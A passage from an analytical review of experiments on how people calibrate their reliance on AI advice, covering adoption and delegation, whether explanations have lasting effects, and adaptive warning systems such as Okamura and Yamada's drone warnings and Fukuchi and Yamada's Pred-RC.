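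For adoption, the team agreed on an answer, saw two AI answers with confidence figures and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 43% to 82%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have reached only 78%.

Teams failed to adopt an AI's right answer in 3.9% of cases where their own first answer was wrong, and they gave up a right first answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of cases. These rates are approximate, because the cases behind them add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 answers recorded. The 1.7% also includes many questions on which an AI agreed with the team's right answer, so there was little to mislead them. Teams gave up a right answer in 12.9% of the 62 cases where neither AI agreed with it.

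Agreement from an AI could also harm the team's decision. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team kept its wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). These few cases accounted for about half of all missed opportunities.

An observer watched recordings of the matches and noted why teams revised their answers. In more than half of the revisions, the team adopted an answer that both AIs had given. The table covers the other 307 revisions.

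| Apparent basis for the choice | Share of revisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 75.2% | 90.9% |
| An AI's explanation | 9.8% | 83.3% |
| No clear basis | 7.2% | 50.0% |
| An AI's reputation | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| A confidence figure | 3.6% | 54.5% |

Explanations seem to have been a better guide than confidence figures, but the comparison is between only about 30 decisions and 11. The table may also understate the role of explanations, because when an expert checks an answer by recognising a fact in the AI's reasons, an observer could easily record this as the expert's own knowledge.

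Gor and colleagues then asked which features of an explanation predicted a right answer and which predicted the team's choice. Explanations that showed an understanding of the question and reasoned coherently tended to accompany right answers. Teams tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, which were weak signs of accuracy. Citing specific clues was the only feature among the best predictors of both. This suggests that people use explanations to judge how likely an AI is to be right, but often rely on the wrong signs. However, another AI, GPT-4o, rated the explanations for understanding and coherence, and it may have rated some highly because it recognised the right answer.

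In one match, one AI agreed with the players' answer at 95% confidence, while another gave a different answer at 80%. The players preferred the second AI's citation because it came from the question itself, and they switched to its correct answer. The researchers report that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues. Nobody assigned these explanations at random, so the figure does not show that the citations caused the switching. The agents that cited clues may have been better in other ways, or clues may have been easier to cite on questions where the right answer was obvious once stated.

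Delegation followed a different pattern, with teams deciding whether to mute an AI mainly by its recent accuracy. They muted up to 30% more on topics where AIs did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more points this way than if they had left their AIs on, and those eight got 79% of the gain that perfect foresight would have brought. But 73% of mutings came too late. Another 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average in a round of twenty.

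The same players therefore tended to rely too little on the AI when they could see an answer and too much when they could not. Part of this difference arises because the benchmark, an ideal muting policy, is based on advance knowledge of the AI's mistakes.

### From adoption to delegation

The finding that explanations help people catch errors does not apply to delegation, because there is no answer yet to check. Effort still matters, since few people will use even a highly accurate cue to decide whether to delegate if reading it takes as long as doing the task.

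A cue that leaves out the answer can still help people judge the AI's chances of being right when they decide whether to delegate. The quiz teams used topics and past results this way when they muted their AIs. Explanations that cite clues are harder to use for delegation because they usually give the answer away. A designer could show only that the AI had found supporting evidence, but the tournament did not test whether this would help people delegate better.

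An explanation can also impress people too much when they are deciding whether to delegate. A general explanation cannot make a particular wrong answer more convincing, as the explanations of the law questions did. But people who are impressed by it and then delegate will not see any odd answers that might have lowered their trust. The estate agents' increased trust suggests that this can happen, although relying more on the AI was usually right in their case.

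The evidence is strongest for self-confidence, because the experiments with estate agents and finance workers measured it in delegation tasks. An explanation can correct people's view of their own ability without revealing any answer. Whether an explanation helps depends on how they judged themselves beforehand. Most participants overestimated their abilities, so lowering their confidence usually made it more accurate. On the easy loans, however, people already underestimated themselves. They expected to be right about 70% of the time when the success rate was about 80%, and the explanation lowered their expectations to 66%.

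## Whether explanations change reliance over many trials

An explanation can improve the current choice without making people better at choosing on their own. Its effect carries over to later trials only if it changes people's choices in those trials in a way that the cue then on the screen can't account for.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct way to test whether explanations have a lasting effect is to show them for the first part of a series of trials, remove them, and compare the choices that follow with those of people who never had any. If people who had explanations still delegate the right tasks more often, they learned something. If both groups now choose alike, the explanations helped only while they were visible. In Lebiere and colleagues' simulation, part of a cue's benefit remained after the cue was removed.

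Explanations might also help people learn sooner how good the AI is. Suppose someone who follows the counting rule starts out believing, as firmly as if they had seen ten cases, that the AI is right 60% of the time, when it is actually right 80% of the time. If they see every result, they need on average thirty trials to get within 5 percentage points of the true figure. If knowing why the AI succeeded or failed made each result count double, they would need fifteen.

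But this person's initial estimate is too low, so an explanation that merely impressed them would also move it closer to 80%. Researchers can tell the two effects apart by giving other participants a poor AI. Explanations that speed up learning should raise reliance on the good AI and lower it on the poor one, whereas explanations that merely impress people should raise reliance on both.

People should also apply what they learn to every relevant task and no others. After being told that the AI often misreads crossed characters, a worker should delegate fewer images of crossed characters, including those in styles they have never seen, and as many of the other images as before. A worker who stops delegating images altogether has only become more wary of the AI in general.

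### Why an average is not enough

Suppose an AI is so reliable that people should delegate every task to it, and they see explanations in only the first thirty of forty trials. The table shows the share of tasks that three imaginary groups delegate.

| Group | Trials 1–10 | Trials 11–20 | Trials 21–30 | Trials 31–40, no explanations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never sees explanations | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
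| Explanations prompt each choice | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| Explanations teach | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 65% |

Explanations raise average reliance by 15 points whether they prompt people in the moment or teach them something they retain. Only the change in reliance over time, especially in the last ten trials, distinguishes the two, because the effect of a prompt disappears when the explanation does.

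The average delegation rate can also stay the same while people get better at choosing what to delegate. In the earlier example, a line crosses a character in a fifth of the images. The AI reads 40% of these crossed images correctly and 90% of the others, while the worker reads 58% of both kinds correctly. A worker who delegates half of each kind gets 69% right overall. One who has learned to delegate 60% of the uncrossed images and 10% of the crossed ones still delegates half of all images but gets 73% right.

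An explanation can also keep people delegating, so they see more of the AI's results, as in the earlier example. By trial 31 they will know more about the AI, even if they have forgotten every explanation. This is still an effect between trials, and a useful one. To separate it from learning through the explanations themselves, researchers have to show everyone the AI's result on every trial.

### Twenty criminal cases

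In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2023) asked people to estimate the jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from a simulated AI. Each participant had either an accurate or an inaccurate AI, which gave either human-like or more abstract explanations. People made an estimate before and after seeing the advice for each case, so the experiment concerns adoption of advice rather than delegation.

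The AI's accuracy had a much broader effect than the type of explanation. People trusted and relied on the accurate AI more. The type of explanation had no general effect on trust, and human-like explanations increased trust only when the AI was accurate. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, found the same pattern for reliance, and a replication gave comparable results.

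Human-like explanations increased reliance on the accurate AI without changing reliance on the inaccurate one. Reliance on the inaccurate AI should have risen too if the explanations had merely impressed people, and fallen if they had helped people learn how good the AI was. Perhaps people find human-like explanations convincing only when the advice already looks sensible. Such explanations would do no harm when the AI is poor, but they wouldn't alert people to the problem either.

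Every participant in the experiment received one of two types of explanation, so we can learn little from the comparison about how people would have behaved without any. The comparison may also understate the effect of explanations, since both types could change behavior by similar amounts relative to no explanation.

Reliance did not decline over the twenty cases, and trust in the accurate AI grew. Steady reliance is reassuring when the AI is accurate, but a decline among people with the inaccurate AI would have been a sign that they were learning.

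Kahr and colleagues also found that a person's trust in one case correlated with their trust in the previous case and with their accumulated trust over all earlier cases. Earlier trust was related to later reliance, and earlier reliance to later trust. If these links are causal, an explanation that raises trust in the third case could still affect reliance in the tenth. But part of the correlation may come from lasting differences between people, like the beliefs that Biswas and colleagues' participants carried from task to task.

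Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, followed people for longer but varied the type of explanation in only two studies, both of which used legal cases. A third study compared early with late errors in the same kind of legal task. In a fourth, people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks, and the study varied the AI's performance, how the AI was described and the uncertainty of the task. The thesis also includes interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Its findings about early experiences and growing tolerance of errors therefore concern experience with an AI and do not show whether explanations could have changed how that experience developed.

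### Six interfaces for the same advice

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six ways of supporting people who chose meals for someone with diabetes. For each of twenty questions, the 108 participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and then saw it again with one of six additions: a written explanation, a visual one, confidence levels, a request for the participant's own confidence, questions from the AI, or a chart of how well the AI and the participant had done so far. Eighteen participants received each addition.

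Suggestions without explanations helped people only slightly, raising their overall accuracy from 65% to 68%, well below the AI's accuracy of about 78%. Among people who had been wrong alone, 42% switched to the right answer after a correct suggestion. Among those who had been right alone, 54% kept their answer after a wrong suggestion. Schemmer and colleagues call these measures relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. They add up to 0.96, close to the 1 expected if people switched equally often after correct and wrong suggestions, so participants showed no ability to tell good suggestions from bad.

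The explanations and confidence levels did not raise trust. Participants rated the system before and after the experiment:

| Addition | Trust, before and after | Reliability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 5.2 and 4.9 | 4.7 and 5.6 |
| Visual explanation | 5.3 and 5.1 | 5.3 and 6.0 |
| Confidence levels | 5.2 and 5.0 | 5.0 and 5.7 |

All three falls in trust could be due to chance. The rises in rated reliability with written and visual explanations were statistically significant, but everyone had also just worked through twenty questions with the AI, which alone might have raised the ratings.

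Confidence levels improved the accuracy of people's answers. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about explanations. In their summary, they report that written explanations improved accuracy. In their results, they report that visual explanations improved it in one paragraph, but report no gain from them in another. Asking people how confident they were and having the AI ask them questions did not significantly improve accuracy.

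The chart of past performance is the addition most relevant to a series of trials, because it tallies the results so that people can compare two records instead of remembering dozens of outcomes. The evidence that it improved accuracy was only borderline, but with 18 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

Each question included all three phases, so no participant answered a later block of questions without explanations. The design could still be used to test whether explanations have an effect across trials. In the second phase of the fifteenth question, a participant responds to a suggestion without an explanation after seeing fourteen explained ones. If written explanations taught people which suggestions to distrust, the group that received them should increasingly outperform the other groups on unexplained suggestions. The table of switches pools all twenty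 questions and all six groups, so it cannot show such a trend. Participants might also treat the second phase as provisional because they know more help is coming.

### Delegating after the explanations stop

*The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 360 people trained with explanations and then had to do without them. They first classified five mushrooms as edible or poisonous. For each one, they saw the AI's estimated probability and a chart of how much each feature had pushed that estimate up or down. About half could also change the features and see how the estimate changed. After each answer, they found out what the AI had predicted.

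People then saw 20 new mushrooms, with no chart, probability or prediction, and chose for each one whether to answer themselves or delegate to the AI. The AI was right on 16 of the 20. A correct decision earned 15 points, and an incorrect one lost 10 points in one group and 25 in the other. Delegating every decision would have earned 200 points with the small penalty and 140 with the large one, while guessing would on average have earned 50 and lost 100, respectively. The size of the penalty should not affect whether people delegate, because the better choice depends only on whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right.

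The two training groups reported similar satisfaction with the explanations and similar trust in the AI, and both leaned towards trusting it. But reported trust poorly predicted what people did next, since many who said they trusted the AI still preferred to decide for themselves.

As a removal test requires, this study has participants make a series of delegation decisions after the explanations are removed. But it has no group that trained without explanations, so any difference in delegation between its two groups could show only that one way of presenting the chart prepares people better than the other. The training is also short, with only five mushrooms. A person who watches an 80% accurate AI classify five examples has about a one in three chance of seeing no mistakes, and people can't learn from an explanation to recognise a kind of failure they have never seen.

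During the twenty test decisions, people who answered themselves learned whether they were right but not what the AI would have said. This missing feedback could have kept them from correcting a mistaken view of the AI's accuracy.

### Explanations and errors in the same experiment

Explanations should matter most after a failure, so a good test has to vary explanations and let people see the AI fail. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of trust in AI where the stakes were high or the information conflicted. None of the six both varied explanations and let participants see the AI fail.

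Of the six studies, Shin's varied explanations but introduced no errors. People trusted the system more when its explanations matched how they already thought about the problem. Klingbeil and colleagues did introduce errors, but they examined the AI's initial accuracy, signs of authority and feedback rather than explanations. Trust declined modestly after the errors, and reliance declined even less. In a study by Fahnenstich and colleagues, higher risk also affected people's stated trust more than their reliance on the AI.

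Fike and colleagues use a small, deliberately narrow sample of six studies and do not present it as a full survey of the field. Still, the gap between trust and reliance after errors matters for anyone testing explanations. A researcher who asked people about their trust might find that explaining a failure had restored it, even though their reliance had hardly fallen in the first place. Fike and colleagues call for experiments that track reliance over repeated interactions, because studying a single error shows little about how people adjust later.

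### Seven questions about videos

*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, October 2026) tracked delegation over successive tasks and also varied the explanation. The 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students in Milan, each answered seven questions about the order of events in short videos. After each question, they inspected what they took to be an AI's answer and rated their trust in it. They then said whether, for a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the output, or delegate fully.

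With each successive task, the odds of choosing a more trusting option (the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) rose by a factor of 1.22. The odds slightly more than tripled from the first task to the seventh, but the 95% confidence interval for this increase runs from a factor of about 1.1 to 9. Trust itself showed no such trend, so people seemed to become more willing to delegate without thinking more highly of the AI.

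The figure of 1.22 describes a change within one person. Averaged over all participants, the same estimate corresponds to odds rising by a factor of only about 1.08 per task, because participants differed so much in their general readiness to delegate that a small effect would not have changed many of their answers.

Chiatti and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. Participants may have learned the task, grown comfortable with the AI or become tired. The earlier participants all saw the videos in the same order, so for them the effect of a task's position can't be separated from the effect of its video. Adjusting for the video left the estimate almost unchanged, at 1.24, but the interval then began at 1.00. Participants also never handed over a task, and their choices had no effect on the next trial.

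Half of the participants saw only a written answer. The other half also got an editable graph of the people, objects and actions in the video, and 16 of these 28 edited it. The graph multiplied the odds of a more trusting choice by an estimated 81, but the confidence interval runs from 21 to 313, and the average effect over all participants is much smaller, roughly a factor of five. Chiatti and colleagues assigned people to whichever version of the website had the fewest participants, not at random, and the groups were small and uneven.

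The graph did not make people's choices match their trust any better. This comparison has its own weakness, because it counts checking the AI's answer despite high trust as a mismatch. By that rule, 79% of the high-trust trials were mismatches. Yet someone who trusts an AI that is right nine times in ten may sensibly check its answer to an important question.

To show that the graph had an effect across trials, the analysis would need to test whether readiness to delegate grew faster with the graph than without it. Instead, it estimates a single trend for all participants. Even a faster rise with the graph would show better calibration only if it was limited to questions the AI answered well.

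Habit could produce a similar trend. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 chess players share each turn with an AI. Players could choose the type of piece and leave the move to the AI, or make the move themselves after the AI chose the piece. Over more than 1,100 turns, players mostly kept the role from their previous turn. Moves after a switch tended to be worse, perhaps because players switched in difficult positions.

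The chess study did not vary explanations, but it is relevant to testing them. If people tend to repeat their last choice, an explanation that leads them to delegate once could keep them delegating after it is removed, even if they learned nothing about the AI. In a test that removes explanations, this habit would look like learning. Researchers can distinguish the two by checking whether delegation changes only on the tasks the explanation was about, since habit would make people delegate tasks whether or not the AI does them well.

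### Professional work with an agent

In real work, people may never find out that the AI has failed. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 designers, product managers, engineers and data scientists half an hour with a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent tended to invent a label from some of the variables and then predict it from the same variables, which made the model's apparent accuracy of more than 90% meaningless.

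Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. Participants who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Participants with more expertise broke the work into parts, questioned its assumptions and completed less of it. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident and found the work less taxing, but their results were no better.

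Ma and colleagues did not vary explanations, and a sample of 20 can only suggest relationships, but two of their observations matter for studies over many trials. First, people's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work, which is a reason for caution about the intentions Chiatti and colleagues recorded. Second, the agent's failure looked like a success, so someone who delegated and saw 90% accuracy would raise their opinion of the agent, and a fluent account of its method might raise it further. Only an explanation that pointed out where the label came from would have let them recognize the result as a failure.

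### Weeks and months of use

First impressions of an AI can change with longer use. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who worked with GitHub Copilot. Right after trying it, 49% said their trust had increased and 17% said it had decreased. After extended use, 39% reported an increase and 37% a decrease. A single-session experiment would have recorded mainly the early increase in trust.

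Yet after extended use, the students agreed more strongly that Copilot's output was as good as a highly competent person's. They may have come to think better of its code while finding other reasons to be cautious. The study did not compare explanations, so it offers no evidence on whether they speed up or slow such changes.

The longest series comes from a survey by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen. According to Ehrhardt, in *From Creepiness to Delegation*, the institute questioned 1,007 Americans about their favourite AI in late 2024 and repeated the questions about every two months until mid-2025, for six rounds in all. Luther and Sarigül report in *From Tools to Companions* that people's intention to use AI started high and declined, with a slight recovery, and that they came to see AI more as a tool and less as a social actor.

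Willingness to delegate also appears to have fallen. The podcast network WRKdefined summarises a six-wave, ten-month study of over 1,000 Americans, which matches this panel in size and timing. In that study, willingness declined most for personally meaningful activities and stayed fairly stable for professional writing. The decline conflicts with the idea that familiarity makes people delegate more, and with the small rise over seven videos. However, Nargund and colleagues cite longitudinal studies in which willingness to delegate increased as AI improved.

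The decline is hard to interpret for several reasons. Only 434 people, or 43%, took part in the last wave, and those who stayed may differ from those who left. IWM's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* required participants to be using AI already or to be open to it, so their interest had more room to fall than to rise. AI models also improved during those months, and a participant's favourite AI may have changed.

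WRKdefined's summary describes the decline as calibration, which would be right if people had stopped wanting to delegate tasks that AI does badly. But the researchers asked about willingness and did not measure how well an AI would have done the tasks. People might equally have become too cautious about delegating personal letters that an AI would have improved, or have decided that they wanted to write those letters themselves. The researchers also did not give different participants different explanations, so the panel cannot show whether better information about AI would have slowed the decline, sped it up or limited it to tasks that AI does badly.

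## Showing a cue only when it is needed

Experiments on explanations usually show them on every trial or not at all. A program can instead show a cue only on the trials where it is likely to improve a person's choice. The idea of offering help only when someone seems to need it is older, and two methods from Seiji Yamada's group at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo apply it to reliance calibration cues. In the first, from 2020, a program warns people who keep relying on an AI that is worse at the task than they are. The second, from 2023, addresses limits of the first by estimating, before each choice, how much a cue would change that choice.

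### The case for and against constant display

Fukuchi and Yamada give two reasons for leaving some cues out. Too many cues can annoy people, especially if a robot speaks them aloud, and people sometimes pay less attention to information that is always on the screen. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of AI disclaimers, describes how people stop noticing repeated warnings. People may also take a warning such as "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" as a sign of honesty, which could make them trust the AI more.

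Even a cue that people read can have side effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying how unsure a language model was. Showing scores for individual words made people accept more of the model's answers, while showing scores for the separate relations in its reasoning did not. However, people who saw the relation scores looked things up elsewhere less often, perhaps because they treated the display itself as a check.

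Good evidence also supports keeping a cue on display. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a motion simulator, with a program that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the program was overall. The other half received continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots with updated information had fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the program's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response did not work. However, the experiment did not test whether they would have done as well if the program had shown its confidence only when it dropped.

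Showing a cue every time also gives people practice with it. Li and Steyvers found that people learned to correct for an overconfident AI over 50 trials, each of which showed the AI's confidence. If a program had shown it on only ten trials, people would have had a fifth of the practice. Those ten would also have been a skewed sample if the program had picked trials where the AI was likely to fail.

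Hani, Margondai and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Machine*, found large benefits from constant information, but their drivers were simulated. The average gap between a driver's trust and the driving assistant's reliability was 0.26 when the assistant gave its confidence, reasons and uncertainty at every decision, and 0.45 when it gave none of these. Each simulated driver made 1,000 decisions, and a simulation cannot show whether a real driver would keep reading the display for that long.

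When a cue is shown only some of the time, people may read meaning into its absence. Suppose an AI misreads 20 of 100 images, and a program warns about 15 of those and no others. The AI is then right on 80 of the 85 images without a warning, or 94%, so a worker can reasonably take the lack of a warning as a sign that the AI is right. If the program catches only 5 of the 20 errors, the AI is right on 80 of the 95 images without a warning, or 84%. That is barely better than its overall accuracy of 80%, but the worker may still find the lack of a warning reassuring.

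### Inferring over-reliance from choices

Okamura and Yamada's method builds on the rule that people delegate when their estimate of the AI's chance of success (*b*) is higher than their self-confidence (*s*). Asking people for these estimates on every trial would interrupt their work, so the program infers the comparison from what they do. If they delegate, it assumes that *b* > *s*. It then checks this against the actual chances of success of the AI (*p*) and the person (*q*):

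- Over-trust: *b* > *s*, although *q* > *p*
- Under-trust: *b* < *s*, although *q* < *p*

Despite these names, the program detects only behaviour, namely over-reliance and under-reliance. The version that Okamura and Yamada tested first dealt only with over-trust and had three steps:

1. Estimate whether the person is currently better at the task than the AI.
2. If so, and the person delegates anyway, mark the trial.
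3. If the program has also marked at least one of the two trials before it, show a warning.

During a period in which a person is better than the AI, delegating on the tenth and twelfth trials triggers a warning on the twelfth, but delegating only on the tenth and thirteenth triggers no warning. The program therefore does not warn people for a single slip or for trying the AI once to see how well it is doing.

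The inference fails when people delegate for reasons other than accuracy, such as saving time. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying *q* by a factor that reflects how much the person wants to do the task themselves. If *q* is 0.86 and *p* is 0.50, a factor of 0.5 lowers *q* to 0.43, which is below *p*, and the program no longer warns the person. They propose finding the right factor by experiment.

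The program also has to determine whether *p* or *q* is higher. A designer could estimate *p* from the AI's sensors and algorithms, and *q* from practice runs in which people work without the AI. The program could then assign each task to the person or the AI, whichever is better at it, but a warning leaves the choice to the person, who may have information that the program lacks.

### The drone experiment

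Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people online to inspect a road for potholes with the simulated drone described earlier. At each checkpoint, participants clicked "Auto" to use the drone's automatic inspection or "Manual" to examine the picture themselves. After the first six checkpoints, a thunderstorm cut the accuracy of the automatic inspection from 90% to 50%. Participants knew that people averaged about 75% accuracy when inspecting manually.

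The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One got no warnings, and each of the others got a different kind: a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a speech balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea." A warning appeared just after the participant clicked "Auto", so it could mainly influence later choices.

The table compares the first six checkpoints with six during the storm. Here *d*′ measures how well the final reports distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them.

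| Warning | Manual choices, good weather | Manual choices, storm | *d*′, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |
| Words | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |

The words worked best. During the storm, only the group that saw them made significantly more manual choices than the group without warnings, and its *d*′ was significantly higher. The researchers think the words helped because they referred to the choice, while the other warnings only signalled that something was wrong. Participants also needed the words less over time. The share of that group that triggered the warning fell from 45% at the tenth checkpoint to 7% at the fifteenth, while in the group with the cartoon drone it rose from 47% to 63%.

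Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups. But manual inspections were right about 86% of the time during the storm, so choosing them more often should have raised accuracy. Expected accuracy is 0.63 × 0.86 + 0.37 × 0.50, or about 73%, with 63% manual choices, and 58% with 22%. The observed figures, 72% and 60%, are close to these. The words therefore probably improved accuracy, but six checkpoints per person were too few to show it clearly.

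The experiment is much weaker evidence that the timing of the warnings matters. No group saw the same words at random moments. The words would also have been good advice at any point in the storm, because people were better than the AI throughout it. All five groups also had a constant indicator of the AI's reliability, so Okamura and Yamada tested whether warnings help when added to a constant display, but not whether they can replace one.

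The analysis also covers only 116 of the 194 people. The other 78 flew the drone too far off the route and did not reach fifteen checkpoints in time. They dropped out after being assigned to groups, so the remaining groups may have differed from each other from the start.

### Warnings in both directions

Okamura's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (2020), extended the method to under-reliance. Seventy people inspected 24 checkpoints while the weather changed twice. The AI was right 88% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. About half the participants saw the same words as before whenever the program detected over-trust or under-trust.

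| Weather | Warnings | Manual choices, first period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, bad, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Bad, good, bad | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Bad, good, bad | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

People's choices followed the weather more closely when they got warnings. But people who began in bad weather and got no warnings also made many more manual choices when the bad weather returned. Okamura suggests that sixteen checkpoints were enough for most of them to learn how the system worked. Warnings may therefore speed up learning that would happen anyway in a long enough series.

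The thesis contains little evidence that the warnings improved results in this experiment. In the group that started in good weather, *d*′ during the bad weather was 1.25 with warnings and 1.12 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Okamura tested changes within each group and did not compare the groups directly. Correcting under-reliance could also have improved results only slightly here. In a separate test, people inspecting by hand in good weather were right 83% of the time, so always using the AI would have raised their accuracy by only about five percentage points.

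In a third experiment, 32 people guided a drone along a ten-kilometre course and could take over from the autopilot at any time. Because there was no single moment of choice, the program counted a person as relying on the autopilot if it had been in control for more than half of the last twelve seconds. Among people who got warnings, the share of manual flying rose from 51% before the bad weather to 74% during it, then fell to 48% afterwards. Among those who got no warnings, it was 67% before, 69% during and 57% after.

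People with warnings strayed 2.4 metres from the course on average, and people without them strayed 3.5 metres, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). The autopilot alone strayed 2.7 metres, and a separate group that flew entirely by hand strayed 3.1 metres. Without warnings, people and autopilot together did worse than either did alone, which suggests that people often took over at the wrong times.

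### Predicting what a cue would change

Okamura and Yamada's program counts wrong choices and reacts once they have happened. It does not consider which tasks they were, or which cues the person has already seen. Fukuchi and Yamada designed Pred-RC (Predictive Reliance Calibrator) to use this history and to act before the choice. For each task, the program does the following:

1. It estimates the AI's success probability, *p*.
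2. It predicts the person's reliance rate if they see the cue, *r*₁, and if they do not, *r*₀.
3. It calculates how far each predicted rate is from *p*.
4. It shows the cue if doing so narrows the gap by at least a set threshold.

In symbols, the program shows the cue if

|*r*₀ − *p*| − |*r*₁ − *p*| ≥ threshold

The paper's formula reverses this inequality, but the text and examples make the rule clear. With a threshold of zero, the program leaves out a cue only if it predicts that the person will do better without it. A higher threshold also leaves out cues that would help only a little.

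In one case from the experiment, the AI had an 85.4% chance of reading an image correctly. The program predicted a 65.7% chance that the worker would delegate the image after seeing the AI's confidence figure, and a 34.9% chance without it. Showing the figure would therefore narrow the gap between the AI's chance of being correct and the worker's chance of delegating from 50.5 to 19.7 percentage points. This 30.8-point reduction passed the threshold. The worker saw a confidence of 0.63 and delegated the image, which the AI read correctly.

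The same worker's previous image, the fifth, shows how the method can fail. The worker had delegated the first three images without seeing any cues, and watched the AI misread them all. They kept the fourth, which the AI would also have misread, and then the fifth, which it would have read correctly. For the fifth image, the program had predicted a reliance rate of 96.2% with the cue and 95.6% without it. The cue could therefore change the gap by at most 0.6 points, so the program left it out. But the worker had good reason to doubt the AI and needed some encouragement to delegate.

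Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the model had learned to rely too heavily on the image's blue background. The AI was good at images of that style, and most workers noticed this and delegated them, but this worker had just seen three failures. The high threshold also contributed, since the researchers had set it to show cues on only about a fifth of the images. Such a wrong prediction is hard to notice in use, because the program shows no cue when it predicts that the person will choose well.

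In a more successful case, a worker saw a confidence of 0.89 for the first image, delegated it and watched the AI read it correctly. The program showed no cue for the next three images, which were in the same style, and the worker delegated those too. For the next two images, which were in an unfamiliar style, the program showed confidences of 0.09 and 0.21, and the worker kept both, which the AI would have misread.

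The program makes its predictions with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. The network receives the sequence of earlier images, cues and choices along with the current image. The program does not have the correct readings, so when workers typed an answer themselves, the network instead uses whether their answer matched the AI's.

Pred-RC's rule accounts only for a cue's effect on the person's next choice. A cue that persuades someone to delegate may also let them see the AI succeed, but the rule leaves out that later benefit.

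### Testing Pred-RC

To collect training data, Fukuchi and Yamada recruited 250 online workers for the image task and kept the 151 who correctly answered questions about the instructions. Workers saw the AI's confidence figure at random, on anywhere from none to all of their sixty images. Because the display was random, a model trained on the data can learn the effect of the cue. If workers had chosen when to see the figure, the model might have learned only what kind of person asks for it.

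The model correctly predicted 81.6% of the choices made by workers left out of its training. But Pred-RC depends on the difference between two predictions, and a model can predict choices well without getting that difference right. If most workers delegate images with a blue background, a model can predict many of their choices from the background alone, without correctly predicting how a confidence figure would change them.

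For the evaluation, the researchers recruited another 91 workers and kept the 52 who passed the same test. Pred-RC controlled when these workers saw the figure, and the researchers varied its threshold to change how often the figure appeared. They scored the workers' choices with the F-score described earlier and compared the results with those of the 151 earlier workers, who had seen cues at random.

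Workers who saw fewer cues made worse choices when the cues appeared at random, but the number of cues mattered little with Pred-RC. The difference between these patterns was statistically significant (*p* = .007). This suggests that a program can leave out many cues without making workers' choices much worse if it chooses well which ones to show. The result does not suggest that constant display is harmful, since workers with random cues did best when they saw the most.

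The comparison is limited because the two groups did the task on different occasions and the researchers did not assign people to them at random. The later group was about four years younger on average and had a smaller share of women (27%, compared with 40%). Across both groups, 138 of 341 recruits were excluded because they failed questions about the instructions. The same rule applied to both groups before the task began, so the exclusions should not favour either method, but the results apply only to people who understood the instructions.

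The groups also differed in how the number of cues was determined. In the earlier data, the researchers set it in advance. With Pred-RC, it depended partly on the worker, because the program shows fewer cues to people it predicts will choose well anyway. Workers who saw few cues may therefore have scored well because they needed little help. This alone could produce part of the flat pattern, even if the program's timing were no better than chance.

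Pred-RC also ignores how well the person would do alone, a weakness of matching reliance to the success probability that Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge. Workers who typed their own answers were right 84.4% of the time. In the case above, where the AI had an 85.4% chance of success, it hardly mattered who read the image. If *q* is the worker's own chance of success, the expected gain in accuracy from showing the cue is

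(*r*₁ − *r*₀) × (*p* − *q*)

For a worker with a *q* of 84.4%, the expected gain is 0.308 × 0.010, or about 0.3 extra correct readings per hundred such images. For a worker with a *q* of 60%, it is 0.308 × 0.254, or almost eight. Pred-RC would treat the two workers alike if it predicted the same reliance rates for both. A designer who wanted to show fewer cues could do better by leaving out those with the smallest expected gain, but would first need to estimate each worker's ability.

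### Adaptive and constant explanations compared

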